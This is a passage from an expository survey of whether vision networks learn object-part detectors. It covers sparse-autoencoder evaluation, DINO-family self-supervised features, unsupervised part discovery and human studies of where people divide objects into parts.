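The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity. If λ is 0.1, activating a latent with a strength of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.05. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE to explain each input with only a few latents.

Several newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK SAE keeps only the *K* most active latents for each input, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE learns a series of nested dictionaries, from small to large.

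In many designs, some latents stop firing altogether. A common solution is an auxiliary loss that trains some of these inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

The loss does not refer to parts or to any other human concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) lists three ways in which latents can fail to match the concepts people use. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several latents, such as one for bus wheels and another for bicycle wheels. In feature absorption, a general wheel latent does not activate on bicycle wheels because a more specific latent represents them. In feature composition, things that often occur together, such as wheels and road, share one latent.

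### Matching latents to the parts of birds

Klotz and colleagues tested how well SAE latents match human labels in a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes. Many of these attributes describe a part, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill. The researchers trained SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 latents on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, and treated each latent as either on or off for each photograph.

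They first looked for the single latent that best matched each attribute. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*, here counted over photographs:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

They then looked for small sets of latents, as follows:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the attribute, usually giving more weight to precision than to recall.
2. Set aside the photographs that activate this latent.
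3. Choose the latent that best matches the attribute's remaining photographs.
4. Stop when the F1 score of the whole set no longer improves or the set has three latents.

A larger dictionary has more chances to match an attribute by luck, and the scores of untrained SAEs rise with size. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score.

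Sets of latents matched the attributes better than single latents did for all four designs and both networks. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per set in one of the SAEs, half the attributes needed no more than five. An attribute is often spread over several latents, just as a part is often spread over several units. For CLIP, even the sets scored well below linear classifiers trained on the labels, so the network's output contains information about the attributes that the latents don't capture.

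The sets, which improve on single latents, count as active if any of their latents is active. A set can therefore combine a latent for striped breasts on one species with a latent for striped breasts on another. But if one latent responds to stripes and another to breasts, a set containing both would also be active for striped wings and plain breasts, so it would match "striped breast" poorly. Klotz and colleagues use a similar example, a striped belly, to argue for sets, but their method can't require two latents to be active at once, so it may miss attributes that the SAE represents as a pattern plus a part.

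### Changing one attribute

A latent can match a label without responding to the attribute itself. If most birds with spotted breasts live in forests, a latent for leaves could match the label "spotted breast" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures meant to differ in only one attribute. For example, one pair shows the same bird in the same pose, first with a plain breast and then with a spotted one.

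When the breast changes from plain to spotted, the "spotted" latents should switch on and the "plain" latents should switch off. The test score is the average change in the "spotted" latents minus the average change in the "plain" latents. It is 2 if both sets respond correctly and 0 if neither responds.

The results for CLIP depended on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Dictionary size with the best match to labels | Response to edited pictures |
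|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 256 | Rises and falls with the match to labels |
| BatchTopK | 512 | Rises and falls with the match to labels |
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks at a small size, then falls sharply |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Stays roughly level |

The clearest warning comes from TopK, whose latents matched the labels better as the dictionary grew but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. This may be because a larger dictionary has more latents that happen to be active when an attribute is present, such as those for particular species or backgrounds.

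The pattern isn't universal. For DINOv2, the response of TopK SAEs fell less when sets of latents were used, and the response of Matryoshka SAEs was best at the largest dictionary sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best size depends on the network and the type of SAE.

They also measured how often latents responded when they should not have. Klotz and colleagues call the rate low, but on average, each edit switched 21% of the sets for unchanged attributes on or off. Faulty edits may have caused some of these reactions. In a blind check of 150 pairs that had passed the automatic filter, people rejected about 11%.

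The bird photographs also show latents responding to a colour regardless of which part of the bird has it. One set of latents matched the label for orange upperparts, but three of the four photographs that activated it most showed birds with orange underparts instead. The SAEs may have had little chance to learn where the colour was, because Klotz and colleagues trained them on a summary of the whole image, not on the activation values at each position.

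### Different scores, different answers

Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs on the values at each position. They used all 27 combinations of three SAE types, three networks and three image collections, and compared several measures of quality.

Their main measure tests whether a language model can explain a latent. They divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid, and another model describes each square in words. The language model receives these descriptions for five images that strongly activate the latent, along with the latent's activation in each square. It suggests what the latent responds to, then predicts the activations for ten other images, five of which are random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

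All 27 SAEs accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in their input, but their explanation scores were much lower, from 0.02 to 0.43. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well without having latents that are easy to describe.

Which SAE was best also depended on the measure. A second score, called monosemanticity, is high if the images that activate a latent resemble each other. The SAE with the best explanation score (0.43) had a monosemanticity of only 0.001, while the one with the best monosemanticity (0.106) had an explanation score of only 0.16. Across all 27 SAEs, neither measure correlated strongly with the other or with any of the remaining measures.

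A small survey gives the explanation score some support. It covered two latents, one for branches and one for water, and the language model's score for each image correlated with people's scores at 0.62. The survey used only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions between squares, the score in one test fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the descriptions do help.

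For parts, however, the grid is a serious limitation. Each square is 56 pixels wide, so a bird's eye would share its square with much of the head, and a wing might extend over several squares. A latent that accurately detects eyes could get a low score because the description of the square doesn't mention the eye.

### Local and global latents

A part detector should also keep responding to the part when the rest of the image changes. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this for latents from three versions of CLIP. They made two crops of the same image, the second shifted by one of the small square patches that CLIP uses, and compared each latent's activations where the crops overlapped. Patches there had the same content in both crops but slightly different surroundings and positions in the frame.

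Ro and colleagues score each latent by how far its activity would have to move, on average, to turn the first map into the second, divided by the diagonal of the shared region. A latent that stays on the same wheel scores close to 0, and one that jumps across the image scores high. They call latents with low scores local and the others global.

| Version of CLIP | Latents | Local | Segmentation score, original | Without local latents | Without global latents |
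|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 24,576 | 71% | 25.9 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| L/14 | 32,768 | 85% | 26.7 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| L/14, larger images | 32,768 | 68% | 24.9 | 15.5 | 24.0 |

The segmentation score is the mean IoU, out of 100, of a linear classifier that labels the regions of an image. Removing the local latents' contribution reduced this score by 38% to 55%, while removing the global latents' contribution hardly changed it. The local latents seem to hold most of the information about where things are, although there were also many more of them to remove.

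Most latents therefore meet one basic requirement for a part detector, but the requirement is loose. For the smallest CLIP, the shared region is 13 patches wide and the cut-off is 0.14, so a latent counts as local if its activity moves by less than about 0.14 × 13 × √2 ≈ 2.6 patches, or 41 pixels. Many eyes and ears in photographs are narrower than that. A latent for a dog's fur or a patch of grass could also pass. Researchers would have to compare the local latents with outlines of parts to find out how many are part detectors.

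## Do networks trained on unlabelled photographs separate parts?

In the first networks trained without labels, few units matched object parts. Newer networks separate parts much better, although most of the evidence concerns the combined activity of many units rather than single units.

### The first self-supervised networks

Bau and colleagues applied network dissection to ten self-supervised networks in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues later extended the comparison to twelve. All but one used AlexNet or a close variant. In the last convolutional layer, these networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. None had as many distinct detectors as an AlexNet trained on scene labels.

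Some part detectors emerged. The network that learned to predict sounds from video frames had some part and object detectors. Detectors for people's heads also appeared in the networks that learned to solve jigsaw puzzles and to restore colour.

Bau and colleagues concluded that training on a task made from the images themselves is much less effective at producing recognisable concepts than training on a large labelled dataset. They also suggested that the units reflect what each task requires. People and cars make sounds, so detecting them helps to predict sound. Detecting pieces of an object helps to reassemble it. Recognising textures may be enough to restore colour. The head detectors in the colour network fit this account less well, unless detecting heads helps because skin and hair have typical colours.

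The first conclusion holds for these tasks but not for self-supervised training in general. Zhou and colleagues found that classifiers built on the early networks' outputs were much less accurate than those built on supervised networks' outputs. The early networks may have had few part detectors because they had learned little about objects.

By 2021, networks trained without labels were nearly as accurate as those trained with them. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a small vision transformer without labels. A linear classifier using its output reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 79.8% for a transformer of the same size trained with labels.

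### Learning from crops

Caron and colleagues called their method DINO. It uses two copies of one network, known as the student and the teacher. Each training step works as follows:

1. Cut several crops from one photograph and randomly alter their colours and sharpness. Two large crops typically cover more than half of the photograph each, and several small ones cover less than half.
2. Run all the crops through the student, but only the large ones through the teacher.
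3. Convert each network's summary of a crop into a list of probabilities. Nobody assigns a meaning to the entries.
4. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities for one crop move closer to the teacher's probabilities for a different crop.
5. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

If *p*ₜ and *p*ₛ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, step 4 reduces

Loss = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₛ

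In step 5, the teacher initially keeps 99.6% of its old weights and takes 0.4% from the student. This makes the teacher roughly an average of the student's last 250 versions.

The two networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every photograph. To prevent this, the software subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no single entry dominates. It also enlarges the differences between entries, so that they can't all be equal.

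Matching crops could favour part detectors, but it could also favour detectors of whole objects. Suppose a car's front wheel is in the corner of one crop and near the centre of another, where it also looks larger and has a different tint. A feature that responds to wheels despite these changes would help the student match the teacher, but so would a feature that responds to whole cars. The loss also compares only the summaries of the crops, so it does not directly constrain the activations at the wheel's position.

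A later version, *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), adds such pressure by hiding some of the small square patches from the student and training it to predict the teacher's output at those patches. If a hidden patch contains part of a wheel, the student has to predict the teacher's output there from the rest of the car.

Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled photographs, but people still influenced what the photographs showed. The team selected web images that resembled those in existing collections, including ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs show one main object, so two large crops of the same photograph are likely to contain much of the same object.

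### Grouping patches by part

A vision transformer computes a list of values, called a patch feature, for every patch of an image. If patches on different dogs' ears have similar features, a simple clustering method should group them.

Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, tested whether DINO separates parts. They first clustered the patches from a set of images and used the network's attention to decide which clusters belonged to objects rather than backgrounds. They then clustered the object patches again into a chosen number of parts and adjusted the parts' edges to fit the image.

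Ten clusters picked out regions such as ears, foreheads and whiskers across different species in 1,500 photographs of animal faces. The method could also match tyres, spokes and saddles on a bicycle and a unicycle using only two images. People chose the number of parts, as with the clusters in StyleGAN.

The most informative comparison is between DINO and a transformer that had the same design and training photographs but learned from class labels. It plots patch features from both networks in two dimensions, using ten images of each of five kinds of animal. DINO's features grouped by body part, with the same part of different species close together, while the supervised network's features grouped mostly by species.

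The two training signals could explain this. Training with class labels rewards a network for separating cats from dogs, so the features of a cat's ear may indicate "cat" more strongly than "ear". However, the plot reduces hundreds of values to two, which can distort the distances between patches.

A separate test suggests that both the training method and the network's design matter. Amir and colleagues used simple maps from four networks to locate objects. The mean IoU with the correct outlines was 75.0 for the DINO transformer, 39.9 for the supervised transformer, 37.7 for a ResNet trained with DINO and 40.0 for a supervised ResNet. These scores are for whole objects, so they don't show that separating parts also requires both.

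### A bird's wing and an aeroplane's

Oquab and colleagues present evidence that DINOv2 features track parts. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most. The first component separated the main object from the background. They then removed the background patches, analysed the object patches from three images of the same category together, and displayed the three leading components as red, green and blue. The same parts had similar colours across images, despite changes in pose and style.

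The pictures don't show that the features change abruptly at the boundaries between parts. A feature that changed gradually from an animal's head to its tail would also give all the heads one colour and all the tails another.

Oquab and colleagues also paired patches in one image with patches in another, making the paired features as similar as possible overall, and kept only the most prominent matches. In one example, patches on an aeroplane's wing matched patches on a bird's wing. They suggest that the features capture regions with a similar purpose in different objects.

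The features might reflect shape or position rather than a shared purpose, since both wings are long, flat and attached to the side of a body. The pairing method also looks for the best available partner for each patch, even if no good one exists. Oquab and colleagues give no score for these matches, and a few selected examples can't show how often wings match wings rather than tails.

*Weakly-Supervised Learning of Dense Functional Correspondences* (2025) reports that a system trained specifically to match parts with the same function does so more reliably than unmodified DINOv2 features. This is a reason for caution about whether DINOv2 features capture what a part is for. One could test this with parts that look different but do the same job, such as a round doorknob and a long lever.

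### Scoring the matches

Matches within a category are easier to score because researchers can use photographs with corresponding points marked by people. The usual collection, SPair-71k, has 18 categories, including animals and vehicles. For each marked point in one photograph, the software finds the patch in another photograph with the most similar feature. The match counts as correct if the patch is close enough to the corresponding marked point.

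Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, compared several large vision transformers in this way:

| Network | Training signal | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 58.7 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 56.1 |
| Web-DINO | Unlabelled images | 32.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 42.6 |
| PEcore | Images with text | 23.1 |

DINOv3 has about six times as many weights as DINOv2 but scores only 2.6 points higher. Web-DINO is as large as DINOv3 and was also trained without labels, yet it scores much lower, so neither size nor training without labels guarantees good matches.

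The ranking also differs from the one in the test of rearranged pieces described earlier, where an older version of SigLIP did better than DINOv2. A network can apparently be good at recognising how an object's pieces fit together without being good at matching a point on one object to the corresponding point on another.

Siméoni and colleagues report that in large networks, the quality of patch features declined after the early part of training, which reduced the benefit of larger networks. For DINOv3, they added a training phase called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network. This suggests that good part features are partly a by-product of the original training signal, which does not reliably preserve them. Gram anchoring isn't defined in terms of parts, but DINOv3's designers used it to protect the features that make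 parts easy to find.

A newer network doesn't necessarily help with a particular part task either. *MeshFM* (2026) learns features for 3D shapes from an image network's features. On a collection of objects with labelled parts, its average score was 0.54 whether the image network was DINOv2 or the newer DINOv3.

### Which step of training produces parts?

Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, tested what makes DINO's features consistent across objects by retraining the same transformer on ImageNet photographs with different parts of the method removed or changed. They measured how well each version classified photographs by looking up similar training images, and how well it matched points in SPair-71k.

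| Training | Classification accuracy (%) | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two large crops | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| Two large and eight small crops (DINO) | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| DINO plus predicting hidden patches (DINOv2) | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| Predicting hidden patches only | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| One large and eight small crops | 47.0 | 10.6 |
| Four altered copies of the same crop | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| Crops from two images of the same class | 31.0 | 7.3 |

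DINO gets most of its ability to match points from training with just two large crops. Adding small crops raises classification accuracy by almost seven points but hardly affects matching. One possible reason is that training rewards the network for producing the same output for a small crop that shows only a wheel and a large crop that shows the whole car. This would encourage the network to treat the wheel as evidence of a car, which helps it classify images but doesn't help it separate wheels from doors.

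Predicting hidden patches improved matching by 10.5 points, but only when the network was also trained to match crops. On its own, it left the network almost unable to match points or classify photographs. Sunagad and colleagues argue that unstable training doesn't explain this failure. They conclude that predicting hidden patches can refine features learned by matching crops but can't produce them by itself.

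Sunagad and colleagues conclude that the crops must come from the same image and show different areas of it. The same-image requirement has good support. Crops from two images of the same class gave a matching score of only 7.3, even though this version used ImageNet's labels to choose the pairs. The low score fits the finding by Amir and colleagues that features learned from class labels group by class. But this version's classification accuracy of 31.0% is far below that of normal training with labels, so the training may have partly failed for other reasons.

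The second claim is too strong. The version trained on altered copies of a single crop scored 20.1 on matching, while the worst versions scored about 7. Using different areas of the image clearly helps, but some of the ability to match points develops without it.

Crop size also matters. When both crops covered a fixed share of the photograph, classification was best at 40% and point matching at 60%. Larger crops overlap more, so they have more parts in common.

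These experiments used 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, compared with the 142 million used for DINOv2, and did not include DINOv3. Sunagad and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden-patch task may contribute more at a larger scale.

### Confusing left with right

In many of its matching errors, DINOv2 picks the right kind of part on the wrong side of the object. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, found that these left-right swaps make up 32.0% of its errors on SPair-71k. DINOv2 matched about 57% of points correctly in this study, so swaps account for about one in seven of all its matches.

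Wang then tried an easier test in which the software chose between the correct part and its counterpart, such as the left eye and the right eye, rather than searching the whole photograph. Guessing would be correct half the time.

In half of the 28,978 cases, the correct part was on the same side of the object's box as in the first photograph, and its counterpart was not. In another 16%, only the counterpart was on that side, usually because the object faced the other way. In the rest, position did not distinguish the two parts. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The middle column is calculated from Wang's published totals.

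| Basis for the choice | All cases | Position favours the correct part | Position favours the wrong part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features | 58.6 | 70 | 33.6 |
| DINOv3 features | 64.9 | 79 | 36.1 |
| CLIP features | 50.0 | 50 | 50.1 |
| Supervised matching system | 90.6 | 95 | 81.6 |
| Horizontal position in the box | 70.3 | 96 | 9.9 |

Choosing the part with the most similar horizontal position, without looking at the image content, gave better overall results than using the features of either DINO network. When position was misleading, both networks did worse than guessing. Their patch features evidently encode where a patch is in the photograph as well as what it shows.

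Position can also help a network match points between photographs. Amir and colleagues used a middle layer of DINO for this task because its features contain more information about position than those of later layers. In their test, layer 9 matched 52.3% of points correctly and layer 11 matched 47.1%. If most pairs of photographs show objects in similar poses, a network can get a good average score partly by relying on position.

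DINOv2's features contain some information about left and right beyond position. Wang compared the features of each photograph with those of its mirror image and kept only the difference. Where the side of the box favoured neither part, this difference identified the correct one in 70.3% of cases, compared with 60.1% for the best rule based on position. *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Semantic Left-Right Understanding of In-the-Wild Images* (2026) likewise describes the left-right information in such networks as real but noisy.

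The supervised system in the table, GeoAware-SC, combines features from DINOv2 and a diffusion model. Its much better results show that further training can largely correct the problem. DINO's training may contribute to it, because DINO's software also flips crops at random. Rewarding a network for giving the same output for a photograph and its mirror image does little to make it distinguish a left eye from a right one.

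Parts that occur more than twice on an object cause similar errors. *MeshFM* sometimes confuses the legs of a chair or the limbs of an animal with one another, and its designers attribute this weakness to DINOv2.

These are failures of part detection only if the list of parts has separate entries for copies of the same part, such as left and right legs. Network dissection gives both legs the label "leg", so a feature that responds equally to both would be a perfect match. By that standard, DINOv2 often identifies the part correctly and fails only to tell which copy it is.

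### Parts that a loss asks for

DINO isn't trained to divide objects into parts, but some other methods are, also without part labels. *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* (Choudhury, Laina and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to divide objects into a fixed number of regions. The loss rewards regions that differ from one another within an image, have similar features across images, look fairly uniform and move with the object when the image is transformed. SCOPS (2019) also rewards compact regions.

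In 2021, Amir and colleagues compared their clusters with both methods on about 5,000 photographs of birds, using four parts per bird:

| Method | Division into parts | Outlines of whole birds used | Mean landmark error | Match with labelled parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | Clustering after training | No | 17.1 | 39.4 |
| SCOPS | Added losses | Yes | 17.7 | 39.1 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Added losses | Yes | 12.3 | 46.0 |

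The landmark error measures how accurately the positions of the four regions predict labelled points on the bird, averaged here over three test sets. The last column measures how much information the regions give about the labelled parts, where 100 is a perfect correspondence. Choudhury and colleagues introduced this kind of score because landmark error is a poor guide to whether the regions themselves are good.

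DINO's features therefore did about as well as SCOPS, without added losses or outlines. Choudhury and colleagues did better, but their advantage can't be attributed to the losses alone, because their network also learned from outlines that separated each bird from its background.

PDiscoNet (van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) uses class labels instead of outlines. It first finds a set number of parts and then uses their features to identify, for example, the species of a bird. Its losses require the parts to be compact, distinct from one another and present in at least some images. Finding a separate region for the beak would be evidence that beaks meet these requirements and help to distinguish species, but weaker evidence that an ordinary classifier would separate beaks on its own.

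The requirements can also determine what counts as a single part. Suppose a loss penalises the average squared distance of a part's pixels from its centre, and a bicycle's wheels are discs of radius 30 pixels with centres 100 pixels apart. A part covering one wheel has a penalty of 30² ÷ 2 = 450. A part covering both has a penalty of 450 + 50² = 2,950, because its centre lies halfway between them. The loss therefore favours separate parts for the front and back wheels, even if their features are identical. A requirement that parts don't overlap would prevent the network from treating an eye as a part within a head.

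PDiscoFormer (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) builds on DINOv2's features, which already distinguish parts well enough that it can relax the requirement that each part be small and compact. It penalises ragged or fragmented regions instead of widely spread ones, so one part can consist of several separate regions of any size, such as a bicycle's two wheels. It found parts more accurately than PDiscoNet, even when both used a transformer.

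## Do learned part detectors draw boundaries where people do?

A unit can respond reliably to wings without matching the region people call a wing. It might miss the tips, include the engines or respond just as strongly to the tail. Most studies can't distinguish these cases, because they measure how much a unit's active region overlaps with one dataset's labels. Their results show that many units respond to roughly the right area, but reveal little about where the boundaries of that area fall.

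### Where does a wing end?

An airliner's wing has no single obvious outline. People could disagree about at least four places:

- The root is where the wing joins the fuselage. A curved panel often smooths the join, so no line separates the two.
- The flaps slide out of the wing's rear edge for landing. They look like part of the wing when retracted, but gaps can separate them from it when they are extended.
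- The engine mount connects an engine to the underside of the wing. An outline could stop above the mount, include it, or include the engine as well.
- The winglet is an upturned tip. It could be the last section of the wing or a part in its own right.

It is also debatable what else counts as a wing. The horizontal surfaces on an aeroplane's tail look like small wings, but people usually call them part of the tail. Birds and insects have wings, and in British English so does a car, where the word means the panel over a wheel. Under the merging rule in *Network Dissection*, the wings of birds and aeroplanes are one concept, because they share an English word. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues kept the parts of different objects separate, and tested aeroplanes' wings in every layer of their AlexNet:

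| Layer | AP of best single unit | AP of best combination | Units in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 12 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 10.9 | 41 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 13.0 | 63 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 36 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 14.3 | 38 |

Combining 38 units in layer 5 triples the best single unit's score for wings, adding 9.6 points. Different units may respond to different views of a wing, which looks long and thin from the front but broad from below. Even the best combination scores far below 30, the cut-off for a part detector, although the network first trained on ImageNet, which has a class called "wing".

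Birds' wings seem to be easier for the network. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mention them as an example of the parts its units cover, but don't give them an individual score.

A high AP for aeroplane wings would be weak evidence that the detector finds their edges, because the test compares boxes and a diagonal wing fills only a small share of its box. A wing 100 pixels long and 15 wide, lying at 45 degrees, has a box about 81 pixels on each side and fills only 23% of it. The regressor also sets the edges of the predicted box, and it learned them from human labels. A unit that fired only at the wing's root could therefore receive an accurate box for the whole wing, as long as the root was always in the same place relative to the rest.

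### How people divide objects

To judge whether a unit's boundaries match people's, we need to know how people choose theirs. In *Parts of recognition*, Hoffman and Richards (1984) suggest that human vision divides objects along concave creases, which point into the object. Their rule relies on a geometric regularity. When two solid shapes penetrate each other, they almost always meet in a concave crease, as a candle and a cake do where the candle enters.

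Hoffman and Richards extended the rule to smooth surfaces, which have no sharp creases, and called it the minima rule. At any point, a surface bends most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The amounts of bending in these two directions are the principal curvatures, with inward bending counted as negative. Along a line that always follows one of these directions, the rule places a cut wherever the curvature along the line is negative and at a local minimum.

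For a wing, the rule predicts a cut at the root, where the surface bends inwards between wing and fuselage. A large curved panel there would make the exact position less certain by spreading the bend over a wider area. The rule also predicts cuts at both ends of the engine mount, but none around a retracted flap, which lies flush with the wing.

The winglet is a harder case because its bend is concave only on the upper side. Hoffman and Richards discuss a similar case, an elbow-shaped block whose only concave crease is on the inside of the bend. The rule determines where a cut through the block starts but not which way it goes, and they found three ways of completing the cut plausible.

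De Winter and Wagemans (2006), in *Segmentation of object outlines into parts*, tested the rule on a larger scale. They asked 201 psychology students to draw cuts across 88 outlines of everyday objects, half of them easy to recognise and half difficult. After adjustment for how often each type of point occurs, 68% of the ends of cuts on easy outlines and 63% on difficult outlines were closest to a concave minimum. The rule therefore describes a strong tendency with many exceptions.

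Some cuts contradicted the rule directly. On an outline of a bent arm, people cut diagonally from the inside of the elbow to its outer point, although Hoffman and Richards had claimed that a part boundary never connects these two types of point. People might divide a wing from its winglet in the same way.

Knowledge of the object may also affect where people cut. Several students separated a fish's head from its body, although the outline hardly bends there. People made an average of 14.3 cuts at a concave minimum on easily recognised outlines and 10.7 on difficult ones, so they chose the same points more consistently when they could recognise the object. De Winter and Wagemans point out that the easy outlines also tended to have more prominent bends, which could explain the difference on their own.

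People only partly agree on where to divide an object into parts. De Winter and Wagemans describe an earlier experiment in which 14 people divided silhouettes into parts. For meaningless shapes, 11 of the 14 agreed on 81% of the lines, but for silhouettes of animals and a leaf this fell to 60%. Five people repeated the task, and they were 87% consistent with themselves for meaningless shapes and 72% for the others. Some of the disagreement between people is therefore variation that would occur even if the same person did the task twice.

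People seem to agree more about how to divide three-dimensional models than flat outlines. In *A Benchmark for 3D Mesh Segmentation*, Chen, Golovinskiy and Funkhouser collected 4,300 human divisions of 380 models, about 11 per model. They describe people as remarkably consistent for most of the models. A 3D model includes creases that a flat outline hides, such as the one between an aeroplane's fuselage and a wing that points towards the viewer.

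### What people count as a part

An object's geometry can suggest where to divide it into parts, but it doesn't determine which parts people will name. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, studied this by analysing the attributes people listed for categories at three levels, such as "vehicle", "car" and "two-door car". Psychologists call the middle level the basic level. For objects, parts made up 20% of the attributes at the broadest level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the most specific level.

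They also found that basic-level categories differ from one another mainly in their parts, while the specific categories within them mostly share parts. A chair and a lamp have different parts, but a kitchen chair and a dining-room chair both have legs and a seat. When people listed parts for specific kinds of plants and animals, they added a description, as in "red petals", to 34% of the parts, compared with 10% at the basic level.

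Many ImageNet classes are specific, such as airliner and warplane. A general wing detector does little to help a network tell these two apart, since both have wings. Detecting a particular kind of wing, such as one that is swept sharply back, helps more. Training on these classes could therefore produce units that respond only to some kinds of wing, even if they respond to the right part of the aeroplane.

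Tversky and Hemenway observe that people who list an object's parts usually don't list the parts of those parts. They mention a car's engine and wheels but not the components of either. By this pattern, a flap would belong to the wing instead of being a separate part of the aeroplane.

Fifteen people also rated how good an example of a part each item was. Their agreement, measured by a correlation that would be 1 if all the ratings were identical, ranged from 0.21 for trucks and 0.25 for cars to 0.66 for saws and lettuces. Tversky and Hemenway call this good agreement, but the figures for vehicles are low. They had chosen the items from parts that people had listed, which probably lowered the correlations because there were few bad examples to agree on.

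### Labels follow one convention among several

*PartImageNet* (2021), which describes a large dataset of photographs with outlined parts, says that no clear rules could keep all annotators consistent about boundaries such as the one between head and body. The dataset's designers required tight outlines in most cases but relaxed this requirement where the boundary was unclear.

Datasets also divide the same object differently. PASCAL-Part, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used, has separate labels for an aeroplane's body, stern, wings and engines. The 7,543 images in OID Aircraft have labels only for the nose, wings, wheels and vertical stabiliser (the upright tail fin). These parts don't cover the whole aeroplane, and a pixel can belong to more than one of them. *Improving Few-Shot Part Segmentation using Coarse Supervision* (2022) describes OID Aircraft's part labels as noisy, and its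 main part benchmark uses only 300 images, selected by hand because their labels looked correct.

The same unit can score differently under different labeling conventions. Suppose a wing covers 800 pixels and the engine beneath it covers 200, and a unit fires on exactly these 1,000 pixels. The unit's IoU with "wing" is 0.8 if the label excludes the engine and 1 if the label includes it.

Even under one convention, two people will draw different outlines. *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset for studying how children collaborate, reports how closely two annotators' boxes matched:

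| Body part | Mean IoU between annotators |
|---|---|
| Adult's face | 0.90 |
| Child's face | 0.89 |
| Adult's left hand | 0.84 |
| Adult's right hand | 0.87 |
| Child's left hand | 0.66 |
| Child's right hand | 0.69 |

Small parts have lower scores partly because an error of the same number of pixels lowers IoU more when the box is smaller. If two annotators' boxes are offset horizontally by 4 pixels, their IoU is 96 ÷ 104 = 0.92 when the boxes are 100 pixels wide, but 16 ÷ 24 = 0.67 when they are 20 pixels wide.

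Disagreement of this size between people limits how well any unit could match their labels, but it can't explain most of the low scores in network dissection. Two people who draw boxes around a child's hand agree far better than a unit and a label do at 0.04, the cut-off for counting as a match. Part of that gap comes from the method, which caps a unit's score by fixing its firing area. The rest comes from real differences between where the unit fires and where people see the part.

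### Units that divide objects differently

Some of these differences follow a recognisable pattern. The table lists examples from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues and from the comparison by Zhou and colleagues of human and automatic descriptions of units:

| What people saw the unit respond to | Closest dataset label | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of a bicycle's wheel | Wheel | The unit covers less |
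| Bird's wing and tail together | Wing | The unit covers more |
| Part of an object and the background beside it | The part | The unit crosses the object's edge |
| Animal's belly or back | Torso | People use a finer division |
| Windows | Chequered | People name an object, the software a pattern |
| Horizontal lines | Crosswalk | People name a pattern, the software an object |

The first three are the clearest cases of units with boundaries that people wouldn't choose. Such units could plausibly help with recognition. The edge of a wing against the sky may identify a bird better than the middle of the wing, which could be any patch of feathers. A unit that detects this edge would respond to sky as well as wing, so the region it responds to wouldn't closely match the outline of any part.

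The belly and the back are a different case, because annotators preferred "belly" to "torso" for birds, cows, horses and sheep, and "back" to "torso" for cats. The mismatch is therefore between two ways people divide an animal, and the unit matches one of them. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the network tends to detect smaller parts. The size of the image region that affects a unit may be enough to explain this. Layer 5 units in a similar AlexNet typically depended on a region about 70 pixels wide, too small to cover the whole torso of a horse that fills the image.

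It is unclear whether the people's descriptions or the software's are better for windows and crosswalks. Photographs of chequered tablecloths and of single windows could settle the question for windows.

Shape could cause similar confusion for parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that many of the additional parts their annotators named have detectors because of their distinctive shapes. An aeroplane's nose resembles a cone, a motorbike's rim is a circle, a car's fender is roughly a semicircle, and a car's grille and a train's window have a grid pattern. If they are right, a "nose" unit might also respond to traffic cones, and on an aeroplane its response would end where the conical shape ends rather than where people think the fuselage begins. Annotators couldn't have noticed this in the naming test because they saw photographs of only one kind of object at a time.

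### The threshold moves the edge

A unit's activation usually fades gradually instead of stopping at a clear boundary. Researchers set the boundary by choosing an activation threshold, so its location depends partly on that choice.

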